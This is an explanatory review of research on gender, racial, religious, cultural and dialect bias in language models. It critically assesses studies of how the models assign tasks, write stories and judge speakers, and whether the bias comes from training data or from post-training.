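| Information about each student | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.12 | below 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Name and year of study | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Name and skills that suit both teams | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

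When given only names, all three models assigned women to interface design and men to core development far more often than the reverse. The bias was strongest in GPT-5.2, the newer of the two OpenAI models. Listing skills reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. If GPT-5.2 were equally likely to assign a woman with suitable skills to either team, it would assign an equally skilled man to core development about 74% of the time.

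The models also tended to assign first-year students to interface design and older students to core development, as though interface design needed less expertise. Entezami and colleagues point out that it may not. If the models do treat interface design as the easier job, assigning women to it implies that women are less able. Otherwise, one could argue that the women were simply given a different job, no worse than core development.

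A teacher would probably not notice the bias. When the models knew the students' skills, 99.2% of assignments went to one of the two suitable teams, so each decision looked reasonable by itself.

Results are less clear when the people are real. In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 developers' profiles from the code-sharing site GitHub, including their biographies, countries and pronouns. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek repeatedly chose six people from groups of ten and gave each a task from a list of 56. According to the paper's summary, women disproportionately received communicative and supportive tasks, but some of the detailed results suggest the opposite. DeepSeek was much less likely to assign clerical, supportive or organisational work, rather than coding, to people who used "she/her" than to people who used "he/him", with ratios between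 0.14 and 0.19.

People who used "they/them" had the clearest disadvantage. In all three models, their odds of selection were less than a fifth of the odds for "he/him" users. The odds for "she/her" users were about 21% lower with GPT-4o-mini, but not clearly different with the other two models. This study is closer to real hiring than one with invented students, but it compares different people instead of matched prompts. Parziale and colleagues adjusted for features such as experience and the technologies mentioned in a biography, but other differences between the developers could still affect the results.

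### Housework and family disputes

Language models don't always follow traditional roles when they assign cooking and childcare. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compares what eight models answer when asked directly who does 22 household tasks with what they write in stories. The direct answers for tasks such as cooking matched human surveys, in which women do more of this work. In the stories, the share of men was higher than in the direct answers for 15 of the 22 tasks, and the shift was among the largest for cooking and playing with children. The models seem to have made the main character male by default, even for work they associated with women. Neither result shows how a model would divide chores between a real couple.

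In *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models 29 disputes between spouses and asked who was right. In one, a spouse insists that the other stay at home with the children, but the other wants the option to work. The researchers gave the spouses men's, women's and gender-neutral names, in different orders. Every model favoured women over people with gender-neutral names, and favoured both groups over men. The published scores imply that in disputes between a man and a woman, GPT-4o sided with the woman about 60% of the time, and the older text-davinci-002 about 82%.

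In disputes about traditional roles, the models also tended to side with the person in the traditionally female role, whatever that person's name was. This contradicts the idea that models always favour men or defend traditional arrangements. Levy and colleagues suggest that the models may favour women because they treat relationships as a female domain, which would itself be a stereotype. Siding with someone in a dispute doesn't show how a model would assign tasks, however. A model could agree that a wife shouldn't have to do all the cleaning and still put her name next to "cook dinner" in a weekly plan.

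A model can also carry out household tasks itself, as the software controlling a robot might. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) told models to adopt a persona, such as "male" or "female", and then find and move objects in a simulated home. GPT-4o-mini completed 52% of the tasks with no persona, about 46% as a man, 56% as a woman and 58% as a non-binary person. Cao and colleagues interpret the low male score as reflecting a stereotype about domestic skill.

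That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The success rates reported for this test are all even percentages, which is consistent with 50 tasks. If there were 50, the male and female personas differ by only five tasks, too few to rule out chance. The experiment also measures how well a model works under a persona, not which member of a household it would ask to do the work.

### Travel and city planning

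A plan can treat people differently even when it assigns no tasks. *Whose Journey Matters?* (2024) trained a classifier to predict from a model's travel advice whether the traveler was a man, a woman or someone from a gender minority. The classifier was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for chance. The models mentioned safety more often for women and gender minorities than for men.

Part of that accuracy may come from the models repeating the traveller details they were given, since "female" was one of the strongest clues that advice was meant for a woman. The difference in safety advice is more informative, but it isn't necessarily a fault. A woman travelling alone may want to know about real risks, but steering her away from places recommended to men would restrict her trip. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show which of these happened.

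City planning raises the same difficulty, because a planner may have good reasons to consider who lives in an area. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Qwen2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, all now old, to act as experts on a planning committee. Each request described a community of mostly men or mostly women, and the model recommended one of two facilities. The facilities included three that models associate with men (an industrial park, a mosque and a sports field) and three that they associate with women (a beauty salon, a shopping mall and a nursing home).

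Su and colleagues report odds ratios of 0.00 and 0.12 for GPT-4, and 0.64 and 0.21 for DeepSeek, where 1 would mean no bias. Links between gender and place also appeared as reasons for the advice in 94.5% of GPT-4's answers, 74% of Qwen's and 52.5% of DeepSeek's. The researchers searched separately for the source and found similar links in web text, in Llama 3 before and after instruction tuning, and in two reward models, which score answers during training.

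Whether the planning advice is biased depends on how the model should use a community's gender mix. Su and colleagues hold that it should stay neutral. But women tend to live longer than men, so recommending a nursing home for a mostly female community could be reasonable, if age is the reason. Recommending sports fields only in mostly male communities is harder to defend, because it could leave women with fewer places to exercise.

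The same three models mostly avoided gender when the researchers asked them to describe a typical user of each place. Their descriptions matched the real pattern of use only 5% to 20% of the time, and those that didn't match were usually gender-neutral.

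## How do models portray race, religion and culture?

Language models can portray race, religion and culture badly in three ways. They may write hostile text about a group, describe a culture through the same few stock details in story after story, or default to a Western culture when the user names none. Training a model not to insult people addresses the hostility, but it may not change the stock details or the Western default.

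### From hostility to flattery

The best-known evidence of hostility concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained on human feedback. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained any of 26 words and phrases, such as "shooting" or "bomb". By this measure, 66% of the continuations were violent, compared with 13% to 15% when the prompt said "Christians" instead.

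The keyword list is crude because it matches parts of words, so "ax" would flag "relax", and "shot" would flag a shot of vodka. But the researchers used the same list for every religion, so false matches can't explain a gap of about 50 points. In a second test, which needed no keyword list, they asked GPT-3 to complete "Audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to". It answered with "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. Among other groups, the most common negative stereotype was "money" for "Jewish", at 5%. Putting a compliment such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt reduced violent completions, but even the six most effective adjectives only lowered the rate to 20%.

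Later models didn't improve steadily. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) notes that versions of GPT-3 trained on instructions wrote less toxic text but did little better on general tests of bias. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023), Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney repeated the experiment with one such model, InstructGPT, and found few violent continuations and only a weak bias. But violent continuations became several times more common when they used common Muslim names in the prompt. The later ChatGPT showed a bias many times stronger than InstructGPT's with either kind of prompt.

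All these models are long out of date, and more recent stories about Muslims are very different. In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) collected bedtime stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. The words most typical of the stories for Muslim parents were "Allah", "faith", "peace", "kindness" and "compassion". This doesn't prove that the link with violence has gone, because a bedtime story is a gentler task than a sentence about two strangers walking into a building. But Giskard notes in *StereoTales* that current models rarely write openly harmful text.

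A flattering portrayal can still be a stereotype, such as a child in a story who is always devout and peaceful. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) studied this kind of bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" for 15 combinations of race and gender, and collected 2,700 short self-portraits. Then they looked for words that were significantly more common for each group than for white people or men, whom they treated as groups that English speakers tend to leave unlabelled.

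Hardly anything in the portraits was rude. A sentiment program that scores text from −1 to 1 gave GPT-4's portraits an average of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's an average of 0.93. The words typical of portraits of white people mostly described colouring, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". For Black people they included "strength" and "resilience", for Asian people "petite", "delicate" and "golden", and for Middle Eastern people "headscarf" and "religious". "Culture" and "heritage" also distinguished portraits of several minority groups from those of white people.

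### Why praise can stereotype

If nearly every Middle Eastern character is religious, readers learn to see religion as what makes someone Middle Eastern, even when the model writes about it warmly. These portraits give white characters individual details, such as freckles, but describe the other characters by their heritage.

Seemingly positive descriptions can also do harm. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the image of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health among Black women. The image implies that they are built to endure hardship, which makes removing the hardship seem less urgent. The words "petite" and "smooth" echo a long tradition of portraying Asian women as exotic and submissive.

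Trying to avoid a stereotype can draw attention to it. In GPT-3.5's portraits, "independent" was typical only of women, and "leader" and "powerful" only of Black people. Describing only women as independent implies that an independent woman is worth remarking on. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias produced these words, but the company hadn't published enough detail for them to check.

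A prompt asking for an Asian woman arguably invites the model to mention that she is Asian. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this objection by comparing the models with people who had answered the same prompt by describing themselves, or an imagined person, as Black or white. The models used more words from lists of racial stereotypes than the people did, though only words that sounded positive or neutral. However, the lists are a poor measure of stereotyping, since GPT-3.5's white characters had more words from the "Black" list than its Black characters did, because the list includes "tall" and "athletic".

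Better evidence comes from 450 stories whose prompts didn't ask for a self-description. In stories about white people and men, the only typical words apart from labels such as "white" were neutral ones like "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and stories about minority characters, especially women, frequently mentioned dreams and hard work.

Some of these patterns appear only when researchers study race and gender together. A word counted as typical of Black women only if it stood out against both the white portraits and the men's portraits. "Resilience" met this test, and both "resilience" and "resilient" appeared mainly in portraits of Black women and other women of colour. The words typical of Latina women included "vibrant", "curvaceous" and "rhythm". A study that compared all women with all men would average these portraits with those of white women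 and could miss the pattern.

### Judgments about dialect

A model's output can also depend on the way someone writes. African American English is a dialect with its own grammar, in which "they be feelin too real", said of bad dreams, means that the dreams habitually feel too real. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether models treat people who use the dialect less favorably. They adapted the matched-guise test from linguistics, in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects without knowing that the test is about dialect.

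The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, describes tests on 12 versions of five models. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and also a set of unmatched tweets in both dialects. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model thought various adjectives were. For an adjective x, the comparison is:

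- q(x) = average of ln[p(x after the African American English text) / p(x after the standard text)]

A q of zero means the dialect makes no difference. A positive q for "lazy" means the model links laziness more strongly with the African American English version. The researchers also asked the models about African Americans directly. The table lists the five adjectives most strongly associated with each kind of prompt.

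| Model | Prompt mentions African Americans | Prompt contains African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

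Unlike GPT-3, GPT-3.5 was trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives it linked with African Americans had an average favourability of 1.05, up from −0.22 for GPT-3. The average for adjectives linked with the dialect rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to hide its prejudice. The same numbers also fit a less dramatic explanation, that people rating answers could see insults about Black people and mark them down, but nobody was checking what the model inferred from a dialect.

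The prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants were already guilty of murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of dialect speakers to death and 22.8% of standard English speakers. No court works like this, so although the figures show that dialect can affect a decision, they don't measure how often it would do so in practice.

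Hofmann and colleagues also write that the models' hidden stereotypes are more negative than any recorded in experiments on people. This claim is weaker than it sounds because the people and the models were tested differently. In the human studies, which began in 1933, researchers asked Americans directly about a racial group, whereas the models' most negative adjectives came from a test that never mentioned race. People might also have given harsher answers to a test like that.

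### Later tests of dialect

Newer research confirms the dialect effect more clearly than the contrast between that effect and models' explicit statements about race. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that every model's output was also unfavourable to African Americans when the prompt mentioned them directly. Whether a model avoids open racial bias may therefore depend on which model it is and how its developer trained it.

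In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, using a scale of 1 to 5. All three rated the African American English versions as less articulate, by a moderate 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. The gaps generally widened when the researchers showed the models both versions together, by an average of about 52% for DeepSeek. Employers who use a model to rank applicants are asking for this kind of comparison.

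Telling the models which dialect they were reading did not make them fairer in these side-by-side comparisons, and it widened the gaps for two of the three. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the 2024 study, but the experiments differ. Hofmann and colleagues mentioned African Americans without showing any dialect, whereas the 2026 prompts named the dialect alongside the tweet. A model could describe a group favorably in general and still rate a sentence lower for being in that group's dialect.

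Effects were smaller in a housing test of ten open models. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) used 260 sentences to compare standard American English with African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. They asked the models to describe the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were about 17% more likely after African American English and 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, but 15% less likely after Nigerian Standard English.

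The models also applied different stereotypes, judging speakers of African American English to be "shady" neighbours and speakers of Nigerian Pidgin to be "foreign" ones. Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English share a nationality but differ in social status, so Abdullah and Orji argue that models penalise low prestige as well as race. But written Nigerian Standard English looks much like other formal English, and a language model wrote the Nigerian versions. The models may have liked the polished prose without recognising it as Nigerian.

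The dialect results also call for caution because the models' adjectives still shifted when Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as liking red or blue. The dialect effects were only modestly larger. For Nigerian Pidgin, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely as descriptions of roommates, which looks more like an erratic response than a consistent stereotype. The results for African American English are more convincing, because the negative word in such pairs rose more than its opposite, and all ten models showed the effect for roommates.

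Models' unfamiliarity with African American English may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the dialect at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Models also tend not to write it. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation, even after text in the dialect. When they had to choose between two continuations, most still chose the standard one more often, though Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time.

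The prejudice extends beyond the United States and beyond race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports mostly moderate to large bias against dialect speakers, although in one test models associated them with being friendly. Much of this research uses open models, partly because the original method needs word probabilities that commercial developers often withhold, so it is uncertain how the leading chatbots of 2026 would do.

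### Stock details for a culture

In *Biased Tales*, Rooein and colleagues collected 5,531 stories with prompts such as "I am an Asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." They varied the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion, using 28 nationalities in all, and calculated which words went with which label. "Desert" had a correlation of 0.87 with Middle Eastern ethnicity. "Dragon" had a correlation of 0.43 with Asian ethnicity, and "ancestor" had the same correlation with African American ethnicity. "Carpet" was typical of Middle Eastern nationalities, and "wisdom" of African ones.

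None of these words is an insult, and a parent who mentions being Egyptian may well want a story set in the desert. A program could identify a family's ethnicity from the story 85.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% by guessing, but that alone isn't a fault. The details become a problem when they never vary. Most Egyptians live in towns or farming villages along the Nile, and a hundred stories set among sand dunes would rarely show a child there a place like her own.

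*Biased Tales* measures this best by comparing how closely stories for the same nationality resemble one another. Stories for Italian families varied the most and stories for Sri Lankan families the least, with a gap of 17 percentage points in average similarity. All three models showed this pattern. Stories for children from non-Western countries also emphasized heritage, tradition and family more, much like the self-portraits in *Marked Personas*.

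When a language model is asked for stories about different countries, it may change little except the setting. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in total. The stories contained national symbols, but nearly all followed the same plot, in which a main character who lives in or has just returned to a small town settles a small local problem by rediscovering old customs and helping to put on a festival or something similar. Someone who read only one story might find it charming and well informed, and couldn't tell that most other countries' stories had the same plot.

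Few of the larger studies examine nationality this closely. Muthukumarana and colleagues varied the country in their bedtime stories for sons and daughters, but they mainly measured differences between the sexes. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, generated 349,920 stories in eight languages, covering every combination of 27 nationalities, six religions, two social classes, three parental roles and three ways of describing the child. They analysed mostly one attribute at a time, focusing on gender. The data could be used to test whether a working-class Nigerian girl gets a different story from a wealthy one, but they leave such combinations to future work.

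### When nobody names a culture

If a parent asks for a bedtime story without naming a country, the model still has to choose a setting, such as an English village with a character named Lily. *Biased Tales* found that "Lily" was a typical word in stories for Christian and white families, so the name isn't culturally neutral, though an English reader might think it is.

Direct evidence about this default is thin, because most studies name a group in every prompt. Rooein and colleagues found some by accident when they checked 100 stories by hand. Nine had openings that ignored the family background in the prompt, and most of those nine had a British or American flavour regardless of the parent's nationality or religion. Nine stories are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that models tend to default to British or American culture when they don't follow the prompt.

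The default varies by language and isn't always Western. In Giskard's *StereoTales*, stories in Hindi linked being a native citizen with being South Asian, while stories in Italian linked it with being European. Spanish and Portuguese stories both leaned towards Latin America. This is reassuring for people who write to a chatbot in Hindi, but it helps less for people in Lagos or Mumbai who write in English, because the language doesn't indicate that they live outside the West.

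### The same models in other languages

*StereoTales* is the broadest test of recent models. It covers about 650,000 stories written by 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one situation, such as a job interview. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages. Other models then extracted the rest of the character's profile from each story.

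To find stereotypes, the researchers looked for pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often. If a is the trait in the prompt and b is one that the model added, they calculated:

- lift = P(b given a) / P(b)

They kept a pair if the lift was at least 2 and statistically significant. For example, if 1% of all characters were Jewish but 3% of high-income characters were, the lift would be 3.

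A panel of 247 people in the UK then judged which pairs reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced some harmful pairs, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and about 200 harmless ones. All 23 models put non-binary characters in the arts, and 12 put Jewish characters in finance. More capable models did no better. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, which tests AI systems and so has an interest in finding faults. The company has published the stories and the code.

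The models' harmful associations varied greatly with the language of the prompt. About half of those a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Other associations, such as women with administrative jobs, appeared in all ten.

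*BIASEDTALES-ML* used only three small models, and language affected them differently. Qwen 3 8B's gender patterns were similar in most languages, while Llama 3.1 8B's patterns in English had little in common with its patterns in several other languages. Only 49.3% of the stories requested in Swahili were written in Swahili, which probably matters more to someone who wanted a Swahili story than any stereotype in it, and also makes the Swahili results especially uncertain.

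### What US categories leave out

Tests built on US categories can detect hostility towards groups that Americans recognise, such as Black people or Muslims, but are much less useful for detecting stock details in stories. "Asian" includes people from both Japan and Sri Lanka, so a test using that category could not have shown that stories for Sri Lankan families were the least varied.

A Western default is even harder to detect. Matched prompts usually name a group, so they can't show what the model writes when a prompt names none. Detecting the default requires prompts that name no group, in several languages, and a judgment about what range of settings would be reasonable.

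The categories can also mean different things in different places. *StereoTales* found more harmful associations with Christians in seven of its ten languages than in the other three, even though Christians are the majority in the countries most associated with those seven. Giskard's explanation is that in English, for instance, models tend to write Christian characters as working-class Latin American immigrants, so the apparent religious stereotype is really about class and origin. This is plausible but untested, because the study measured pairs of traits and can't separate three that occur together.

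Some newer datasets draw on local knowledge of stereotypes. SHADES, which Margaret Mitchell and others released in 2025, has 304 stereotypes in 16 languages. People familiar with each region judged whether the stereotypes exist there. *FairI Tales* (2025) covers more than 80 identities in India, with about 20 stereotypes for each, gathered from the public and filtered by experts. According to *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), studies with SHADES and similar datasets find that stereotyped behaviour varies between languages with no single pattern.

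Lists of stereotypes can only reveal stereotypes that someone has already written down, and they are awkward to turn into matched prompts. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) could use only 194 of the 304 SHADES stereotypes in English and 158 in Chinese. It had to drop "Working women can't be good mothers", for example, because replacing "women" with "men" would also mean changing "mothers".

Spotting stock details and plain mistakes in a story may require readers who know the place it describes. *TALES* (2025) recruited 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages in India to judge stories by six models in English and 13 Indian languages. The prompts included a visit to a local market and a tourist's stay with a family. Someone who has shopped in that market would notice an error that a reader in London would miss.

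Models are a doubtful substitute for such readers. When Giskard had the 23 models rate the same pairs of traits as the British panel, the models' ratings broadly agreed with the panel's, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But the models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than the panel did, and those about religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful. The panel was about 90% white and lived in one country, so it may have missed stereotypes that readers elsewhere would recognise.

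## How far does the training data explain the bias?

The 2021 argument is that unequal participation and crude filters skew the web text, a model trained on that text picks up the skew and may exaggerate it, and the model's output then joins the text used to train the next model. Much of this was inference at the time. Researchers have since tested most of these steps, usually on models whose developers publish the training data. They have good evidence that training text can cause bias, but they have also found changes in bias during post-training that this text doesn't explain.

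### What a blocklist removed

The makers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) deleted every page containing one of about 400 "bad" words. Bender and colleagues predicted that this would weaken the influence of LGBTQ spaces online, but they had no counts. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) provided counts by comparing versions of the dataset with and without the blocklist. Margaret Mitchell, one of the stochastic-parrots authors, also worked on this audit.

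The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. These made up 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into clusters that were largely about sex, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be harmless. So the prediction was right, although most pages in this small sample were the kind the list was meant to remove.

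Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect, using software that had learned from 60 million tweets and US census figures on race.

| Dialect of the page | Share removed by the blocklist | Share of the pages that remained |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

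Some of this gap may come from the method. The blocklist includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and software trained on tweets may treat the same word as a sign of African American English. The software also identifies dialect rather than the author's race, so the table doesn't show how much text by Black authors the filter deleted.

The blocklist isn't the main reason African American English is so rare in C4. If the blocklist removed 42% of the pages in the dialect and the rest make up 0.07% of C4, their share without it would have been only about 0.11%. Most of the shortage arose earlier, perhaps because people write web pages in a more standard English than they use in tweets. C4 also includes only pages that software rated at least 99% likely to be English, and this filter may have excluded some dialect writing.

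The pages in C4 are similarly unbalanced by location. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, C4 had about 340 hosted in India and three in Nigeria, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites use servers abroad, so these figures exaggerate the gap by an unknown amount.

### Changing the text to see what happens

Finding a skew in the data doesn't show that it affects the model. Dodge and colleagues looked for a connection using UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions about pairs of people from different ethnic groups, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model tended to give favourable answers about Jewish people and unfavourable ones about Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs containing "Jewish" were positive, compared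 with 65.7% for "Arab".

This is weak evidence, because with only two groups, the data and the model would lean the same way half the time by chance. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show a causal link. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built software that finds mentions of demographic groups in Common Crawl and rates how the text portrays them, which should make it easier to compare more groups.

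In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared OLMo 7B, an early model in the OLMo family, with Dolma, the public dataset it was trained on, across 220 occupations. For each occupation, they took 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that named the job. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, with "homemaker" at the top. They then generated over 3 million texts with three versions of the model. In texts from the version before post-training, the share of women in each job closely followed the share in Dolma.

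Even a strong correlation between the training text and a model's bias doesn't show how changing the text would affect the bias. Writing about nurses differs from writing about engineers in more than its pronouns. It probably mentions comfort and kindness more often, for example, and a model might produce "she" because of those words. If so, replacing the pronouns near "nurse" would barely reduce the bias. To test this, researchers have to change only the pronouns and train the model again.

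Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, tested the effect of gendered pronouns in the training data, using a family of models that all trained on the same public text in the same order. They took saved copies of four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the point where 7% of the training remained, and repeated that last stretch with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21% this way. Because the text and its order were otherwise identical, the pronouns are the only plausible explanation for any difference between a retrained model and the original.

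The retrained models scored lower for bias on two short tests. One used the WinoBias pronoun puzzles. The other, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring the stereotypical pronoun to favouring the opposite one. Retraining barely affected the models' scores on a general test of language prediction.

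This is the best evidence that the wording of pretraining text causes bias, but the experiment was narrow. The researchers replaced "he" with "she" and left "she" alone, so the new text was overwhelmingly about women. A model that learned to prefer "she" for everyone would follow the stereotype for nurses and break it for engineers. On a test with equal numbers of both, it would score 50% and look unbiased, even though it would never write about a man. That can't explain the largest model's reversal, but it may explain some of the smaller drops. Neither test involves stories or letters, and Lum and colleagues found that short tests are a poor guide to which model is least biased in those.

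### Does a model exaggerate its data?

Bender and colleagues also predicted that models would amplify the biases in their training text. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, report that four models released that year did so. They wrote 15 ambiguous sentences, such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", and asked the models questions such as who was late. Each sentence had four versions, with the two jobs in either order and with "he" or "she". A model that relied on grammar or on the situation would give the same answer for either pronoun.

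The models' answers depended heavily on the pronoun. With "she", they chose the stereotypically female job 6.8 times as often as the male one, and with "he" they chose the stereotypically male job 3.4 times as often as the female one. The paper's abstract gives the range as 3 to 6 times. The models mentioned only 5% of the time that the sentence was ambiguous.

Kotek and colleagues then compared the models' choices with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, and with US employment statistics. For "he", the choices had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics. This makes sense for models trained on text, since people write what they believe about jobs and seldom check the statistics. For "she", the correlations were 0.49 and 0.46, too small a difference to mean much with only 30 jobs. The models' choices for "she" were more stereotyped than either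 the ratings or the statistics, but those for "he" were not.

These results don't show that the models amplified their training data, because Kotek and colleagues compared the models' answers with public opinion and the workforce, not with that data. The form of the question may also have produced some of the exaggeration. If a model gives "nurse" a probability of 70% and always picks the more likely answer, it will say "nurse" every time. The models gave the same answer in all three attempts 90% of the time, which fits this explanation. Newer models may avoid such answers, as GPT-4o did on BBQ, but still write stereotyped characters.

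Thaler and colleagues could measure both the training data and the output. They report slight amplification: women made up a smaller share of the people in OLMo 7B's writing than in Dolma. Their formula subtracts the share of women in the data from the share in the output for each job, then averages the differences over all jobs. If the share rose from 80% to 95% for nurses and fell from 20% to 5% for engineers, the average difference would be zero, although both stereotypes would have become much stronger. The formula can therefore detect an overall shift towards men, but not a wider gap between jobs.

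Nobody has yet worked out how much bias a given imbalance in the training text will produce. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on the training process, notes a lack of studies that measure this relationship across every stage of training. A developer who wanted half of a model's fictional engineers to be women couldn't guarantee it by making half of the engineers in the training text women.

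### What post-training changes

Post-training also uses data, including sample answers and people's preferences, but this data isn't the uncurated web text that Bender and colleagues had in mind. Comparing a model before and after each stage shows what this later training adds. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter base model of OLMo 3, which has only had pretraining, with copies saved after three further stages. The model learned first from sample answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from tasks that software can mark as right or wrong.

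Each copy wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, without being told the person's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model wrote about a woman half the time for a given occupation, the finished model would do so about 76% of the time. For most of the occupations, the share of women in the finished model's stories was well above their share in the US workforce.

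The sample answers don't explain this. Female words were only 7.7% more common in them than male words, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. A model that copied those associations would have become more likely to write about men. Gadhia and colleagues do not identify the cause. Part of the first increase may come from a difference in prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description while the later copies followed an instruction. The three later copies all had the same kind of prompt, but the margins of error for their results overlap widely.

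Post-training moved the skew towards women but left much of the stereotypical difference between jobs in place, in the terms used for Lum and colleagues' formulas. Across all four copies, the odds that the person was a woman were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. Thaler and colleagues found that post-training the older OLMo 7B also made women less scarce without removing the stereotypical associations.

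Post-training also changed how varied the stories were when the prompt stated the person's gender. The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. After each of the three post-training stages, stories about men were much more varied than the base model's. Stories about women also became more varied after the first stage, but by less, and after the other two stages they were not clearly more varied than the base model's.

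Other biases change at different stages of training. In tests of hiring decisions, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that age bias in OLMo models grew when they learned from sample answers and hardly changed afterwards. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores of text for different demographic groups but left the groups' ranking much the same. These results come from few models, so they don't establish that any one stage usually causes the bias.

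Evidence from commercial models also shows that pretraining text doesn't fully explain the bias. In OpenAI's 2024 study of how users' names affect responses, four models had far lower rates of harmful stereotypes after reinforcement learning. Training can also weaken one bias and leave a related one in place, as when GPT-3.5's training reduced its bias against African Americans but not its bias against their dialect.

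Models also differ in bias more than their broadly similar training text would suggest. In the bedtime stories for sons and daughters, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a far stronger lean than Mistral 7B. Both developers presumably trained on a lot of web text, but they haven't published their full datasets, and the models also differ in size and design. The difference in bias could therefore come from the training text, the post-training or something else.

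Open models at least let researchers look for the source of a bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) describes a method that takes 4,442 sets of open-ended prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples. For each bias, researchers can check whether it already existed after pretraining and read the examples connected with it.

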